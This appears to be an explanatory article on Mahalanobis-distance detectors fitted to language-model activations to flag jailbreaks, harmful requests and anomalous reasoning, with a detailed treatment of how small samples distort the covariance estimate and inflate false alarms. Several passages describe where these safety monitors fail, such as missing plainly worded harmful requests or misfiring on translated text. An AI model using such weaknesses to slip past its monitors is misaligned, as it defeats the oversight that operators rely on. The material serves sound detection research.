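# When Gaussian detectors on neural network activations can be trusted: sample size, covariance estimation and false alarms

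## How a Gaussian detector on activations works, and what it means to trust it

A neural network turns each input into a series of vectors, one per layer, called activations or hidden states. In Llama-3-8B, a mid-sized open language model, each activation holds d = 4096 numbers. Similar inputs tend to have similar activations, so a Gaussian detector fits a multivariate Gaussian (normal) distribution to the activations of known examples and flags a new input if its activation lies too far from that distribution. The detector measures how far using the Mahalanobis distance, which the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis introduced in 1936. Researchers now use it to catch harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training) and inputs unlike the data they fitted the detector to.

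The detector adds little computation because the network already computes the activations, and the simplest version needs no harmful training examples. The covariance matrix is hard to estimate, because it has millions of entries and practitioners often have only a few hundred or a few thousand prompts.

### Building the detector

A language model computes a separate activation at every token (a word or piece of a word), so a detector's designer must first choose which to use. Most safety work uses the activation at the last token, because in most language models each activation depends only on the text up to that token, and only the last can reflect all of it. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) compared this choice with averaging the activations over all tokens in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They paired a Gaussian detector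 with a guard model, which is a language model trained to label conversations safe or unsafe. They tested the pair on eight sets of unsafe conversations, one of a kind found in the guard model's training data and seven of kinds absent from it. The pair caught an average of 44.8% of the unsafe conversations with last-token activations and 39.3% with averaged ones. The gap appeared only with activations from the guard model, whose training signal enters through the last token. With activations from the base model, which lacked that training, the two results were within a percentage point of each other.

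The next step is to compute the mean and the covariance matrix of the n activations x₁, …, xₙ:

μ̂ = (1/n) ∑ᵢ xᵢ

Σ̂ = (1/n) ∑ᵢ (xᵢ − μ̂)(xᵢ − μ̂)ᵀ

The diagonal of Σ̂ holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries record how pairs of coordinates vary together. Inverting Σ̂ gives the one-class score, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a new activation x from the mean:

s(x) = (x − μ̂)ᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ (x − μ̂)

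The formula is easier to read along the principal directions of Σ̂, which are perpendicular axes u₁, …, u_d along which the fitting data are uncorrelated, with variances λ₁, …, λ_d. In those terms the same score is

s(x) = ∑ⱼ (uⱼᵀ(x − μ̂))² / λⱼ

Each term is the squared deviation along one direction divided by the usual variance in that direction, λⱼ. When λⱼ is small, even a small deviation adds a lot to the score, and an error in estimating λⱼ also has a large effect.

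The detector flags an input x if its score s(x) exceeds a threshold t. The false alarm rate is the share of new benign inputs that it flags, and t is meant to set that rate. One can take t from theory. If benign activations are exactly Gaussian and their true mean and covariance are known, the score follows the chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, whose average is d. At d = 4096, an ordinary input is therefore at a distance of about √4096 = 64 from the mean, which agrees with the range of 50 to 100 that Feng and colleagues give as typical. One can instead take t from data, as the score that a chosen share of benign inputs exceeds. Feng and colleagues did this with 2,160 safe conversations and a rate of 1%, so about 22 of the conversations scored above their threshold.

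Often there is more than one kind of normal input. An image classifier for ten kinds of object has ten clusters of activations, and a single Gaussian over all of them would also cover the empty space between. The class-conditional version computes a mean μ̂_c for each class c and scores an input by its distance from the nearest:

s(x) = min_c (x − μ̂_c)ᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ (x − μ̂_c)

Here Σ̂ is usually a tied covariance, one matrix for all classes, computed from each example's deviation from its class mean. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, sorted the distances from each image to the class means. Ordinary images lay close to one mean and far from the others. For out-of-distribution images, which come from a different source than the fitting data, the distance to the nearest mean differed much less from the other distances.

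### An example in two dimensions

Suppose that activations have only two coordinates, and that benign ones have mean (0, 0), variance 1 in each coordinate and a covariance of 0.9 between the two. The benign cloud is then a narrow ellipse, with variance 1.9 along the diagonal and 0.1 across it. Two new inputs arrive:

| Input | Euclidean distance from the mean | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Benign inputs at least as far out |
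|---|---|---|---|
| A = (2, 2) | 2.83 | 8 / 1.9 ≈ 4.2 | about 12% |
| B = (1, −1) | 1.41 | 2 / 0.1 = 20 | about 0.005% |

A is twice as far from the mean as B by Euclidean distance. But A lies in the direction in which benign inputs vary most, and roughly one benign input in eight is as far out by Mahalanobis distance. B's two coordinates deviate from the mean in opposite directions, which is very rare for benign inputs. The chi-squared threshold for a 1% false alarm rate in two dimensions is 9.2, so the detector passes A and flags B. *Trust The Typical* (2026) reports a similar effect on real text, with far better separation of safe from toxic text when the distance takes the covariance of the safe data into account. It uses sentence embeddings, which come from models built to summarise a text as a vector, instead of a chat model's activations.

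### Two classes and the shape of the boundary

Someone who has harmful examples as well as benign ones can fit a Gaussian to each group and ask which of the two makes x more probable. With subscripts h for harmful and b for benign, and |Σ| for the determinant, the log-likelihood ratio is

L(x) = ½ (x − μ_b)ᵀ Σ_b⁻¹ (x − μ_b) − ½ (x − μ_h)ᵀ Σ_h⁻¹ (x − μ_h) + ½ log(|Σ_b| / |Σ_h|)

Positive values favour the harmful class. *WAQS* (Zhu and Khalili, 2026) gives the same ratio for a method of steering a model's behaviour, and adds a constant for how common each class is.

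Multiplying out the brackets leaves one term that is quadratic in x, namely −½ xᵀ(Σ_h⁻¹ − Σ_b⁻¹)x. With a tied covariance the two inverses are equal, this term vanishes, and so does the determinant term:

L(x) = (μ_h − μ_b)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ x − ½ (μ_hᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ_h − μ_bᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ_b)

This is linear in x, so the boundary L(x) = 0 is a straight line in two dimensions and a hyperplane in higher dimensions. Statisticians call the method linear discriminant analysis. With separate covariances, the quadratic term stays and the boundary is curved, and the method is called quadratic discriminant analysis.

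Giving each class its own covariance can change the verdict on an input as well as curve the boundary. If the harmful mean is at B in the example above and the covariance is tied, the ratio is L(x) = 10(x₁ − x₂) − 10 and the boundary is the line x₁ − x₂ = 1. The point C = (−1, 1), the mirror image of B, has a one-class score of 20, the same as B's. Yet L(C) = −30, which is strongly benign, because C is far from the benign mean and even farther from the harmful one. If the harmful class instead has its own covariance, with variance 1 in every direction, L(C) is about 5.2 and C is classified as harmful. The boundary is then a hyperbola with the benign region between its two branches. A tied two-class detector can therefore miss an input that resembles neither class. The one-class score would catch that input, but it measures only how unusual an input is, not whether it is harmful.

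### Where the method came from and where it is in use

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) introduced the nearest-class score with tied covariance as a detector for deep image classifiers. Lee and colleagues base their case for Gaussians on softmax, the function a classifier uses to turn activations into class probabilities. If each class is Gaussian and all classes share a covariance, the class probabilities take exactly the softmax form. But softmax probabilities do not imply Gaussian classes with a shared covariance, and Lee and colleagues say only that trained features "might also" follow such Gaussians.

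Experiments by Lee and colleagues made the method popular. In one, they took a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested it on pictures of house numbers. They set the threshold to give a 5% false alarm rate on ordinary photographs. The Gaussian score alone detected 54.5% of the house numbers, compared with 32.5% for the classifier's own confidence. Adding a small adjustment to each test image and a weighted sum of scores from several layers raised detection to 96.4%. But they tuned these additions on 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and 1,000 house numbers. When they tuned on artificially perturbed photographs instead, without using any house numbers, detection was 75.8%.

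They also reported AUROC, the probability that a random anomalous input scores higher than a random normal one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The bare score reached 0.94.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied the one-class score to language models as a way to reject strange or harmful requests. They fitted a mean and covariance only to activations of prompts from their helpfulness data, then tested whether prompts from their harmlessness data scored higher. The best AUROC was about 0.85, in the middle layers of a model with 52 billion parameters. It came from a modified score, which subtracts from the usual distance a second distance computed from only the diagonal of the covariance matrix. The modified score beat the usual distance at every layer and model size they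 tried. A linear classifier on the same model's activations reached an AUROC of 0.94 with only ten harmful prompts in its training data.

Safety researchers in 2025 and 2026 have used the distance in several ways, including alongside a guard model to catch misbehaviour that the guard's training data did not cover. In tests by Feng and colleagues, adding the distance to the guard raised the average share of failures caught across all eight sets from 38.8% to 44.8%, at a 1% false alarm rate on familiar conversations. Across the seven unfamiliar sets alone, the average rose from about 31% to 38%.

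Gaussian detectors are also used for mechanistic anomaly detection, which tries to detect from a model's internals when it has reached an answer in an abnormal way. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when certain names appeared in the prompt and to follow a faulty rule when others did. They fitted detectors to easy, trusted examples and tested them on hard ones. The detectors generally did well on arithmetic tasks. On the other tasks, the average AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B, one of the two models, stayed below 0.8 and was often close to chance. No detector worked for all models and tasks. In preliminary trials, the modified score of Bai and colleagues did worse than the plain distance, so that improvement may not carry over to other settings.

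A third group of methods detects jailbreaks while the model runs. *TrajGuard* (2026) tracks the distance of the hidden states from a benign reference as the model generates its answer. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a version with a diagonal covariance, which flagged 92% to 100% of prompts built on a well-known family of jailbreak templates across four models. It flagged 27% to 92% of harmful requests written in plain words without a template. A supervised detector on the same hidden states separated those plain requests almost perfectly, so the hidden states contained the necessary information and the distance missed part of it.

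### Counting the unknowns

A covariance matrix is symmetric, so one with d rows has d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries. For d = 4096 that is about 8.4 million, and a detector with separate covariances for two classes needs twice as many. A thousand prompts provide 1,000 × 4096 numbers, or about 4.1 million, which is fewer than the number of entries to estimate in even one covariance matrix.

The dimension ratio γ = d/n is about 4 here. The plain detector inverts the sample covariance without any correction, which is impossible once γ reaches 1. After their mean is subtracted, n points span at most n − 1 directions. The estimated variance in every other direction is zero, so computing the score would require dividing by zero. Zhu and Khalili had this problem with 4096-dimensional activations and used shrinkage, which alters the matrix before it is inverted. For one of their scores, Johnston and colleagues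 first projected the data onto the directions in which the trusted examples varied.

Having more examples than dimensions is not enough either. *Linear Discriminant Analysis with Gradient Optimization* (2025) notes that the sample covariance is already ill-conditioned when the two numbers are close, so small errors in the data become large errors in the inverse. In a more extreme case, *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) describes poor detection with a covariance matrix estimated from 60 data points.

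The image experiments of 2018 showed little sign of this. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and the network's final features had 512 dimensions, so γ was about 0.01. Lee and colleagues recognised that the estimates depend on the training data and repeated the test with fewer images, but detection performance stayed high. Safety datasets vary much more in size. Feng and colleagues had 85,164 labelled conversations, safe and unsafe together, while the prompt moderator in *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2025) works from as few as 1,000 samples, with a tied covariance and a corrected inverse.

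The number of entries can also overstate the problem, since activations do not use all their dimensions equally. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) argue in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* that activations have far more structure than their nominal dimension suggests. Without that structure, anomaly detection in so many dimensions might be statistically hopeless. Their baseline, a Mahalanobis detector fitted only to safe prompts, reached an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.91 on six language models. This is well above the 0.5 expected by chance, but well below the 0.97 to 0.99 of a linear classifier trained with unsafe examples.

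### Three senses of "trustworthy"

An AUROC of 0.9 settles only one of the three questions that determine whether a detector deserves trust. A detector can do well on one of them and badly on the other two.

**The false alarm rate matches the rate the threshold was set for.** If the threshold is set for 1%, about 1% of new benign inputs should trigger an alarm. If 100 prompts in 100,000 are harmful, a true rate of 1% means 999 false alarms, which a small team can perhaps review, while a true rate of 10% means 9,990. The match also holds only for benign inputs of the kind used to set the threshold. When Feng and colleagues translated harmless conversations into Swahili, the combined monitor flagged 98.4% of them, while the guard model alone flagged none. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the fitting data reduced the combined monitor's rate to 7.6%.

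**Real anomalies rank above benign inputs.** AUROC measures this over all possible thresholds at once. Detection power, the share of anomalous inputs flagged at a fixed false alarm rate, measures it where the detector will operate, and the two can leave quite different impressions: the bare score with an AUROC of 0.94 on house numbers missed almost half of them at a 5% false alarm rate. (Papers on image classifiers often count normal inputs as the positives, so their "true negative rate at 95% true positive rate" is detection power at 5% false alarms.)

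A detector can rank inputs well and still have the wrong false alarm rate. If an error doubled every score in the two-dimensional example, the order of the inputs and the AUROC would not change, but the share of benign inputs scoring above 9.2 would rise from 1% to 10%. Conversely, a detector that flags 1% of inputs at random has a 1% false alarm rate but flags anomalous inputs no more often than benign ones.

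**A trustworthy detector should give the same verdicts when refit on new data.** Two teams might each draw 1,000 benign prompts from the same source and fit the same kind of detector. Both detectors could flag 1% of benign inputs and have equal AUROC, yet disagree about which inputs to flag. If their false alarms were independent, the second detector would flag only 1% of the benign prompts that the first one flagged. A user's benign request would then be refused because of which prompts happened to be in the sample. Published error bars seldom measure this disagreement. Bai and colleagues report the spread of AUROC over three random splits of their data, and Chen and colleagues report it over five random seeds, but AUROC can stay steady even when many of the individual prompts above the threshold change.

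## What too few samples do to the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix

The Mahalanobis score divides by the variances λⱼ, which are the eigenvalues of the estimated covariance Σ̂. The principal directions uⱼ are the eigenvectors of Σ̂. The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the true covariance Σ are unknown. Along any unit vector v, the true variance is vᵀΣv and the estimated variance is vᵀΣ̂v.

If we choose v before seeing the data, the estimated variance along v has a typical relative error of √(2/n) for Gaussian data, or only about 1.6% with 8,192 examples. But the principal directions come from the same data as the variances. The first, u₁, is the direction in which the fitting data happen to vary most, and the last, u_d, is the one in which they happen to vary least. In thousands of dimensions there are many directions to choose from, so this selects those where chance has pushed the estimated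 variance furthest up or down.

The largest sample eigenvalue, λ₁, is the maximum of vᵀΣ̂v over all unit vectors v, so it is at least as large as the estimated variance along the true top direction. That estimate is right on average, apart from a factor of (n − 1)/n that comes from estimating the mean, so λ₁ is too large on average. The same argument with a minimum shows that the smallest sample eigenvalue, λ_d, is too small on average. The sum of the eigenvalues stays about right because it is the total variance, so underestimates of the small eigenvalues roughly offset overestimates of the large ones. Johnstone and Paul (2018), in *PCA in High Dimensions*, credit Charles Stein with first stressing that sample eigenvalues are more spread out than the true ones. In one of their simulations, the true eigenvalues ran from 5 to 25 and the sample eigenvalues from less than 1 to more than 50.

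Chance patterns in the fitting data do not carry over to new inputs. If every true variance is 1, a new benign activation has variance 1 along u_d, however small λ_d is. *High-dimensionality effects in the Markowitz problem and other quadratic programs* (El Karoui, 2010) analyzes the same underestimation of variance in finance. An investor seeking the least risky portfolio puts money into directions with small estimated variance, much as the Mahalanobis score puts weight on them. With 100 assets and 250 days of returns, the estimated minimum portfolio variance is about 40% below the true minimum.

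### The Marchenko–Pastur law

In 1967 Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur worked out how far the eigenvalues spread when n and d both grow and γ = d/n stays fixed. If all true eigenvalues equal 1 and γ is below 1, the histogram of sample eigenvalues approaches the density

f(x) = √((x − a)(b − x)) / (2πγx), with a = (1 − √γ)² and b = (1 + √γ)²

The density is zero outside the edges a and b, and the smallest and largest sample eigenvalues converge to a and b respectively. The eigenvalues have mean 1, which is the correct value, and variance γ. When there are few dimensions per example, the eigenvalues are close to 1 and the sample covariance can be trusted.

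With 8,192 examples of 4,096-dimensional activations, γ = 0.5 and the edges are (1 − 0.707)² ≈ 0.086 and (1 + 0.707)² ≈ 2.91. Inverting the covariance matrix turns these into weights of about 11.7 and 0.34, so a deviation along u_d adds about 34 times as much to the score as an equal deviation along u₁, even though the true distribution has the same variance in every direction.

| γ | Examples at d = 4096 | Smallest sample eigenvalue | Largest sample eigenvalue | Ratio |
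|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 409,600 | 0.81 | 1.21 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 40,960 | 0.47 | 1.73 | 3.7 |
| 0.25 | 16,384 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 8,192 | 0.086 | 2.91 | 34 |
| 0.9 | 4,551 | 0.0026 | 3.80 | about 1,440 |

As γ rises to 1, the largest eigenvalue stays below 4, while the smallest falls to zero. Most of the distortion is therefore in the smallest eigenvalues, which the detector divides by. The 2018 CIFAR-10 detector belongs in the first row, which helps explain why estimation error affected it so little.

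### Why the true covariance drops out

Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so a law for equal eigenvalues might seem beside the point. For the plain detector it applies anyway. Write each activation as xᵢ = μ + Σ^½ zᵢ, where the coordinates of zᵢ are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Going from x to z is called whitening. Substituting into the formula for the sample covariance gives

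Σ̂ = Σ^½ W Σ^½, with W = (1/n) ∑ᵢ (zᵢ − z̄)(zᵢ − z̄)ᵀ

W is the sample covariance of the whitened data. El Karoui uses the same factorisation for Gaussian data. For a new input x with whitened version z, the deviation x − μ̂ equals Σ^½(z − z̄), and the score becomes

s(x) = (z − z̄)ᵀ Σ^½ (Σ^−½ W⁻¹ Σ^−½) Σ^½ (z − z̄) = (z − z̄)ᵀ W⁻¹ (z − z̄)

Σ has cancelled. *ReMaD* (2026), a paper on detecting out-of-distribution inputs, describes the Mahalanobis distance as ordinary Euclidean distance after whitening. That is exact when Σ is known. When Σ is estimated, W⁻¹ remains in the middle, and W is the matrix one would get from n activations whose true variance was 1 in every direction. Its eigenvalues follow the Marchenko–Pastur law whatever Σ was. (The eigenvalues of Σ̂ itself do depend on Σ, and Marchenko and Pastur gave a more general equation for them.)

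So structure in the activations doesn't help the plain detector. Even if 50 of 4096 directions held 99% of the variance, the problem would still have 4096 dimensions, because the plain inverse rescales the weak directions until they count as much as the strong ones. On Gaussian benign inputs, the distribution of the detector's scores depends only on d and n, and is exactly what it would be if all 4096 variances were equal. For the same reason, standardising each coordinate before the fit leaves every score unchanged.

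### How much the plain inverse overstates distances

Even in one dimension, an unbiased variance estimate has a biased reciprocal. An estimate that is 20% too low raises the reciprocal by 25%, while one that is 20% too high lowers it by only 17%. *Fundamental Limits of Stability Inference in High-Dimensional Complex Systems* (2026) shows that for n Gaussian observations with a known mean, the reciprocal averages n/(n − 2) times its true value. With 1,000 observations, it is 0.2% too large on average.

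The bias of a matrix inverse grows with the dimension. For independent Gaussian activations with an estimated mean,

E[Σ̂⁻¹] = n/(n − d − 2) · Σ⁻¹, provided that n > d + 2

With 1,000 examples, the factor is 2.0 at d = 500, 10.2 at d = 900 and 125 at d = 990. For large n and d, it is close to 1/(1 − γ).

El Karoui relies on a sharper classical result, which gives the whole distribution of the error. For a fixed deviation a from the mean,

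aᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ a = aᵀ Σ⁻¹ a · n/χ²

where χ² is a chi-squared variable with n − d degrees of freedom. At d = 4096 and n = 8192 the factor is about 2, with a typical variation of 2%, in whatever direction a points.

This is compatible with weights that differ 34-fold because a was fixed without reference to the fitting data, so after whitening it has a small component along nearly every principal direction of W. Some of these components get far too much weight and others too little, and the average weight is 1/(1 − γ) = 2. Only a deviation lined up with one particular principal direction would get a weight of 11.7 or 0.34. The remaining 2% still matters because, at this dimension, the scores of benign inputs would vary by only about 2% if Σ were known.

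### Strong directions and the threshold for seeing them

Many data sets have a few directions with much more variance than the rest. In 2001, Iain Johnstone proposed the spiked covariance model for such data, in which all true eigenvalues equal 1 except for a few larger ones, called spikes. One of the motivating data sets held 162 recordings of a speech sound, each measured at 256 points, and several of its sample eigenvalues were much larger than the others. *EigenTrack* (2025) applies the model to the hidden activations of language models to distinguish structure from noise.

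A spike has to be strong enough to leave a mark. Let one true eigenvalue be ℓ, with direction v, and let θ be the angle between v and the estimated direction u₁. If ℓ is at most 1 + √γ, the largest sample eigenvalue converges to the Marchenko–Pastur edge (1 + √γ)², just as it would with no spike, and u₁ becomes perpendicular to v. If ℓ is larger than 1 + √γ,

λ₁ → ℓ (1 + γ/(ℓ − 1))

cos²θ → (1 − γ/(ℓ − 1)²) / (1 + γ/(ℓ − 1))

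Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, proved the sudden change at 1 + √γ, now named after them, for complex-valued Gaussian data. Baik and Silverstein (2004), in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, proved the eigenvalue limits for real data as well, without assuming a Gaussian distribution. The angle between the sample and true eigenvectors matters as much as the eigenvalue. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) concludes that ordinary principal component analysis, which treats the sample directions as the true ones, can fail even on Gaussian data.

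Johnstone and Paul give a short derivation of the bias. Put the spike on the first axis and rotate the other axes so that the noise coordinates are uncorrelated in the sample, with sample variances ν₂, …, ν_d. The sample covariance then has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal and in its first row and column. The first diagonal entry, s, is close to ℓ. The other entries of the first row, b₂, …, b_d, are chance correlations between the spike and the noise, and bⱼ² averages ℓνⱼ/n. The largest eigenvalue solves

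λ₁ = s + ∑ⱼ bⱼ² / (λ₁ − νⱼ)

Each term in the sum is of order 1/n. With ten noise coordinates and thousands of examples, the sum is negligible. With γn noise coordinates, it converges to γℓ/(ℓ − 1), which is the bias in the formula above. The same chance correlations also tilt u₁ away from v, and although each has a tiny effect, their combined effect is large.

At γ = 0.5 the threshold is 1.71 and the formulas give these values:

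| True variance ℓ | Largest sample eigenvalue | Angle between true and estimated direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.91 | 90° |
| 2 | 3.00 | 55° |
| 3 | 3.75 | 33° |
| 10 | 10.56 | 14° |
| 100 | 100.51 | 4° |

The row for ℓ = 3 describes a direction with three times the ordinary variance. Its sample eigenvalue is 3.75, and cos²θ is 0.875/1.25 = 0.7, so the estimated direction is off by 33°. New data have a variance of 1 + 2 × 0.7 = 2.4 along the estimated direction, so the fitted value of 3.75 is 56% too high. The error also changes from sample to sample, since the part of u₁ perpendicular to v points in a random direction. Two teams that each fitted a detector to their own 8,192 examples would get estimates of this direction about 46° apart.

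These errors do not cancel when the matrix is inverted. The correct weight along v is 1/3, but the plain inverse gives about 2/3, the same factor of 2 that applies to every fixed deviation. The estimated top direction contributes only 0.19 of that (0.7/3.75). The other 0.48 comes from the 30% of v's squared length that lies along other sample directions, many of which have eigenvalues that are far too small. Correcting the top eigenvalue from 3.75 to 3 would therefore raise the total weight from 0.67 to 0.71, slightly further from the correct value. *Optimal Shrinkage of Eigenvalues in the Spiked Covariance Model* (Donoho, Gavish and Johnstone, 2013) finds that the best corrected value depends on how one measures the error, because of the angle between the estimated and true directions.

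Adjusting eigenvalues does not help when a spike is below the threshold. In *Optimal Recovery of Mahalanobis Distance in High Dimension*, Gavish, Talmon and colleagues (2019) study data in which a few signal directions are buried in noise and the distance is meant to count only the signal. They prove that once a signal direction is too weak, no correction in the broad class they consider can recover its contribution to the distance.

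Directions with unusually low variance behave similarly, and they matter more to a detector because it weights them most. Baik and Silverstein show that when γ is below 1, a true eigenvalue less than 1 − √γ produces a sample eigenvalue below the bulk, and the formula for λ₁ also gives its value. At γ = 0.5, a true variance of 0.1 is estimated as 0.044, so its inverse is 22.5 instead of 10.

### No more examples than dimensions

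With n ≤ d, Σ̂ has at least d − n + 1 zero eigenvalues, so it has no inverse. One thousand prompts in 4096 dimensions give at least 3,097 zero eigenvalues. If all true variances are 1, the nonzero eigenvalues lie between (√γ − 1)² and (√γ + 1)², here between 1.05 and 9.1. Every one of them is too large, because the variance of all 4096 directions is spread over only 999. The threshold for a spike is still 1 + √γ, so a direction with almost three times the ordinary variance can go undetected, and directions with unusually low variance produce no separate eigenvalue.

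Software will often still return a score by using the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the nonzero eigenvalues and ignores the directions where the eigenvalue is zero. If the true variances are equal, those directions hold about 76% of a new input's squared deviation, and the average score of a benign input is about 323 instead of 4096. Σ also no longer cancels, because the pseudo-inverse does not split into factors as the ordinary inverse does, so the result depends on the true covariance.

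Just past this point, at n = d + 1 and n = d + 2, the inverse exists for Gaussian data, but its average is infinite.

### Which results are exact

The whitening identity and the count of zero eigenvalues follow from algebra, so they hold for any data and any sample size, although the whitening identity requires Σ to be invertible. The factor n/(n − d − 2) and the chi-squared law are also exact at every sample size where they apply, but they require independent Gaussian examples.

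The Marchenko–Pastur edges and the spike formulas are limits for large n and d, but simulations suggest that they become accurate at fairly small sizes. Baik and Silverstein drew samples at γ = 0.5 with true spikes of 3 and 4 and one quiet direction of 0.1. For the spike of 3, the predicted sample eigenvalue is 3.75, and they observed 3.78 with 1,000 dimensions and 3.55 with 100. Paul (2007), in *Asymptotics of Sample Eigenstructure for a Large Dimensional Spiked Covariance Model*, shows that above the threshold the deviations from the limit are approximately Gaussian. Their standard deviation here should be about 0.09 with 1,000 dimensions and 0.28 with 100, so both results are within one standard deviation of the prediction. For the quiet direction, the prediction is 0.0444, and they observed 0.0437 with 1,000 dimensions and 0.0398 with 100.

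The limits also hold when some of the model's assumptions are relaxed. With coordinates that took only the values −1 and 1, Baik and Silverstein observed 3.76 and 3.62 for the same spike. Their theorems require only a finite fourth moment, which excludes very heavy tails. *Limit theorems for sample eigenvalues in a generalized spiked population model* (Bai and Yao, 2008) allows an arbitrary covariance apart from the spikes, so the other eigenvalues need not be equal. *Eigenvectors of some large sample covariance matrix ensembles* (Ledoit and Péché, 2009) relates the sample eigenvectors to the true ones for a general Σ, without assuming spikes.

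All of these extensions still assume that each example has the form Σ^½ z, where the coordinates of z are independent. El Karoui shows how much the results depend on this assumption by multiplying each Gaussian example by its own random factor. Two such models can have the same mean and covariance and still give quite different results, and risk is underestimated more than in the Gaussian case. Whether real activations are close enough to the standard model has to be tested empirically.

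Independence between examples is just as important, and easy to lose. Suppose a set of 8,192 prompts contains 4,096 distinct prompts, each appearing twice. The nominal γ in 4096 dimensions is 0.5, and the formulas predict a smallest eigenvalue of 0.086 for W. But the sample covariance is the same as for the 4,096 distinct prompts alone, and has no inverse. Prompts written from a shared template, or several tokens taken from one conversation, cause a milder form of the same problem.

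## Why the plain detector raises far more false alarms than its threshold promises

With 8,192 examples of 4096-dimensional activations, the plain inverse roughly doubles squared distances. The chi-squared threshold for a 1% false alarm rate is only about 5% above the average benign score, so this doubling pushes nearly every benign input over the threshold. For independent Gaussian activations, exact formulas for the false alarm rate at any n and d show that the problem persists at sample sizes most practitioners would consider ample.

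### The ideal score

If the detector had the true mean and covariance, its score would be the sum of the squares of the whitened coordinates z₁, …, z_d, which are independent standard Gaussian variables. That gives the chi-squared law:

s(x) = z₁² + … + z_d² ~ χ²(d)

Each square has variance 2, so the standard deviation of the score is √(2d). At d = 4096 that is only about 90.5, so benign scores fall in a narrow band, and the highest 1% begin at about 4,310. Inflating the scores by 5% would hardly matter in two dimensions, but here it moves about half of the benign scores past the threshold.

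### The score of a new input

A detector in use has to estimate both parameters, which changes the score of a new input in two ways. The deviation x − μ̂ now includes the error in the estimated mean, so its covariance is (1 + 1/n)Σ instead of Σ. The estimated inverse also multiplies the squared distance of any fixed deviation by n/χ², where χ² has n − d degrees of freedom. A new input is independent of the fitting data, and for Gaussian data the estimated mean is independent of the estimated covariance. The deviation therefore counts as fixed, and the two effects multiply:

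s(x) = (n + 1) · χ²(d) / χ²(n − d)

The two chi-squared variables are independent. If each is divided by its degrees of freedom, their ratio follows the F distribution, which leads to the usual form of the result:

s(x) ~ (n + 1)(n − 1)d / (n(n − d)) · F(d, n − d)

*Data-Adaptive Subset-Size Selection for Minimum Covariance Determinant Estimation* (Li and Jin, 2026) gives a similar short proof. The numerator contains the factor n − 1 because Li and Jin divide the sample covariance by n − 1 instead of n. The formulas and figures below do the same, which lowers every score by about 0.01% at n = 8,192.

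F(d, n − d) has a mean very close to 1 unless n is close to d, so the average score of a new benign input is about

nd/(n − d) = d/(1 − γ)

At n = 8,192 the exact average is 8,196 and the standard deviation is 256, so the chi-squared threshold of 4,310 is more than 15 standard deviations below the average. A detector meant to flag 1% of benign inputs therefore flags essentially all of them. Flagging only 1% would require a threshold of about 8,810.

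Doubling every ideal score would give a standard deviation of only 181. The rest of the spread arises because the inverse weights directions unevenly. The standard deviation grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ)^(3/2), faster than the mean.

Hardly any of this variation comes from which examples happened to be sampled. Detectors fitted to separate samples of 8,192 examples would have average benign scores that differ by only about 4. They would all have the same false alarm problem, so agreement between repeated fits is not evidence that the threshold is right.

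The same correction appears in signal processing, where data are often complex-valued with a known mean of zero. Drašković and Pascal (2017), in *New insights into the statistical properties of M-estimators*, note that estimating the covariance replaces the chi-squared distribution with a beta prime distribution, which is a rescaled F distribution.

### The score of an input from the fitting data

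Inputs from the fitting data behave quite differently. Each one pulls the estimated mean towards itself and adds to the estimated variance along its own deviation, and both effects lower its score. For Gaussian data the result is

s(xᵢ) ~ (n − 1)²/n · Beta(d/2, (n − d − 1)/2)

*Assessing and Visualizing Matrix Variate Normality* (Počuča, Clark and colleagues, 2019) states this Beta law alongside the chi-squared law for known parameters and traces the Beta law to work from 1972. When each class has its own covariance, n is the number of examples in that class, not in the whole data set. *Model-Based Clustering with Sequential Outlier Identification using the Distribution of Mahalanobis Distances* (2025) likewise uses the Beta law with a separate sample size for each Gaussian in a mixture.

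The average score of the fitting data is (n − 1)d/n, or almost exactly d, however large the estimation error is. It doesn't even depend on the data being Gaussian. Adding up the scores gives

∑ᵢ s(xᵢ) = trace(Σ̂⁻¹ ∑ᵢ (xᵢ − μ̂)(xᵢ − μ̂)ᵀ) = trace((n − 1)I) = (n − 1)d

for any data set whose covariance has an inverse. Someone who tests a new detector on its own fitting data and finds an average score of 4,096, just as the chi-squared law predicts, has therefore confirmed only this identity.

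A simple formula connects the two kinds of score. Let s_out be the score that an input gets from a detector fitted without it. If the fit includes the input, its score is approximately

s_in ≈ s_out / (1 + s_out/n)

With n = 8,192, an outside score of 8,192 becomes an inside score of 4,096, and an extreme outlier's outside score of 100,000 becomes only about 7,570. However far away an input lies, its inside score cannot exceed (n − 1)²/n, a bound that Pires and Branco (2019), in *High dimensionality*, give for every data set. Here the bound is 8,190, so at γ = 0.5 the average new benign input, with a score of 8,196, scores higher than any fitting input can.

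### Thresholds taken from the fitting scores

Setting the threshold at the 99th percentile of the fitting data's scores, instead of using the chi-squared law, slightly increases false alarms. The fitting scores have the same average as the ideal detector's scores but less spread, with a standard deviation of about √(2d(1 − γ)), or 64 at n = 8,192. Their 99th percentile is about 4,244, which is lower than the chi-squared threshold and less than half of the correct one.

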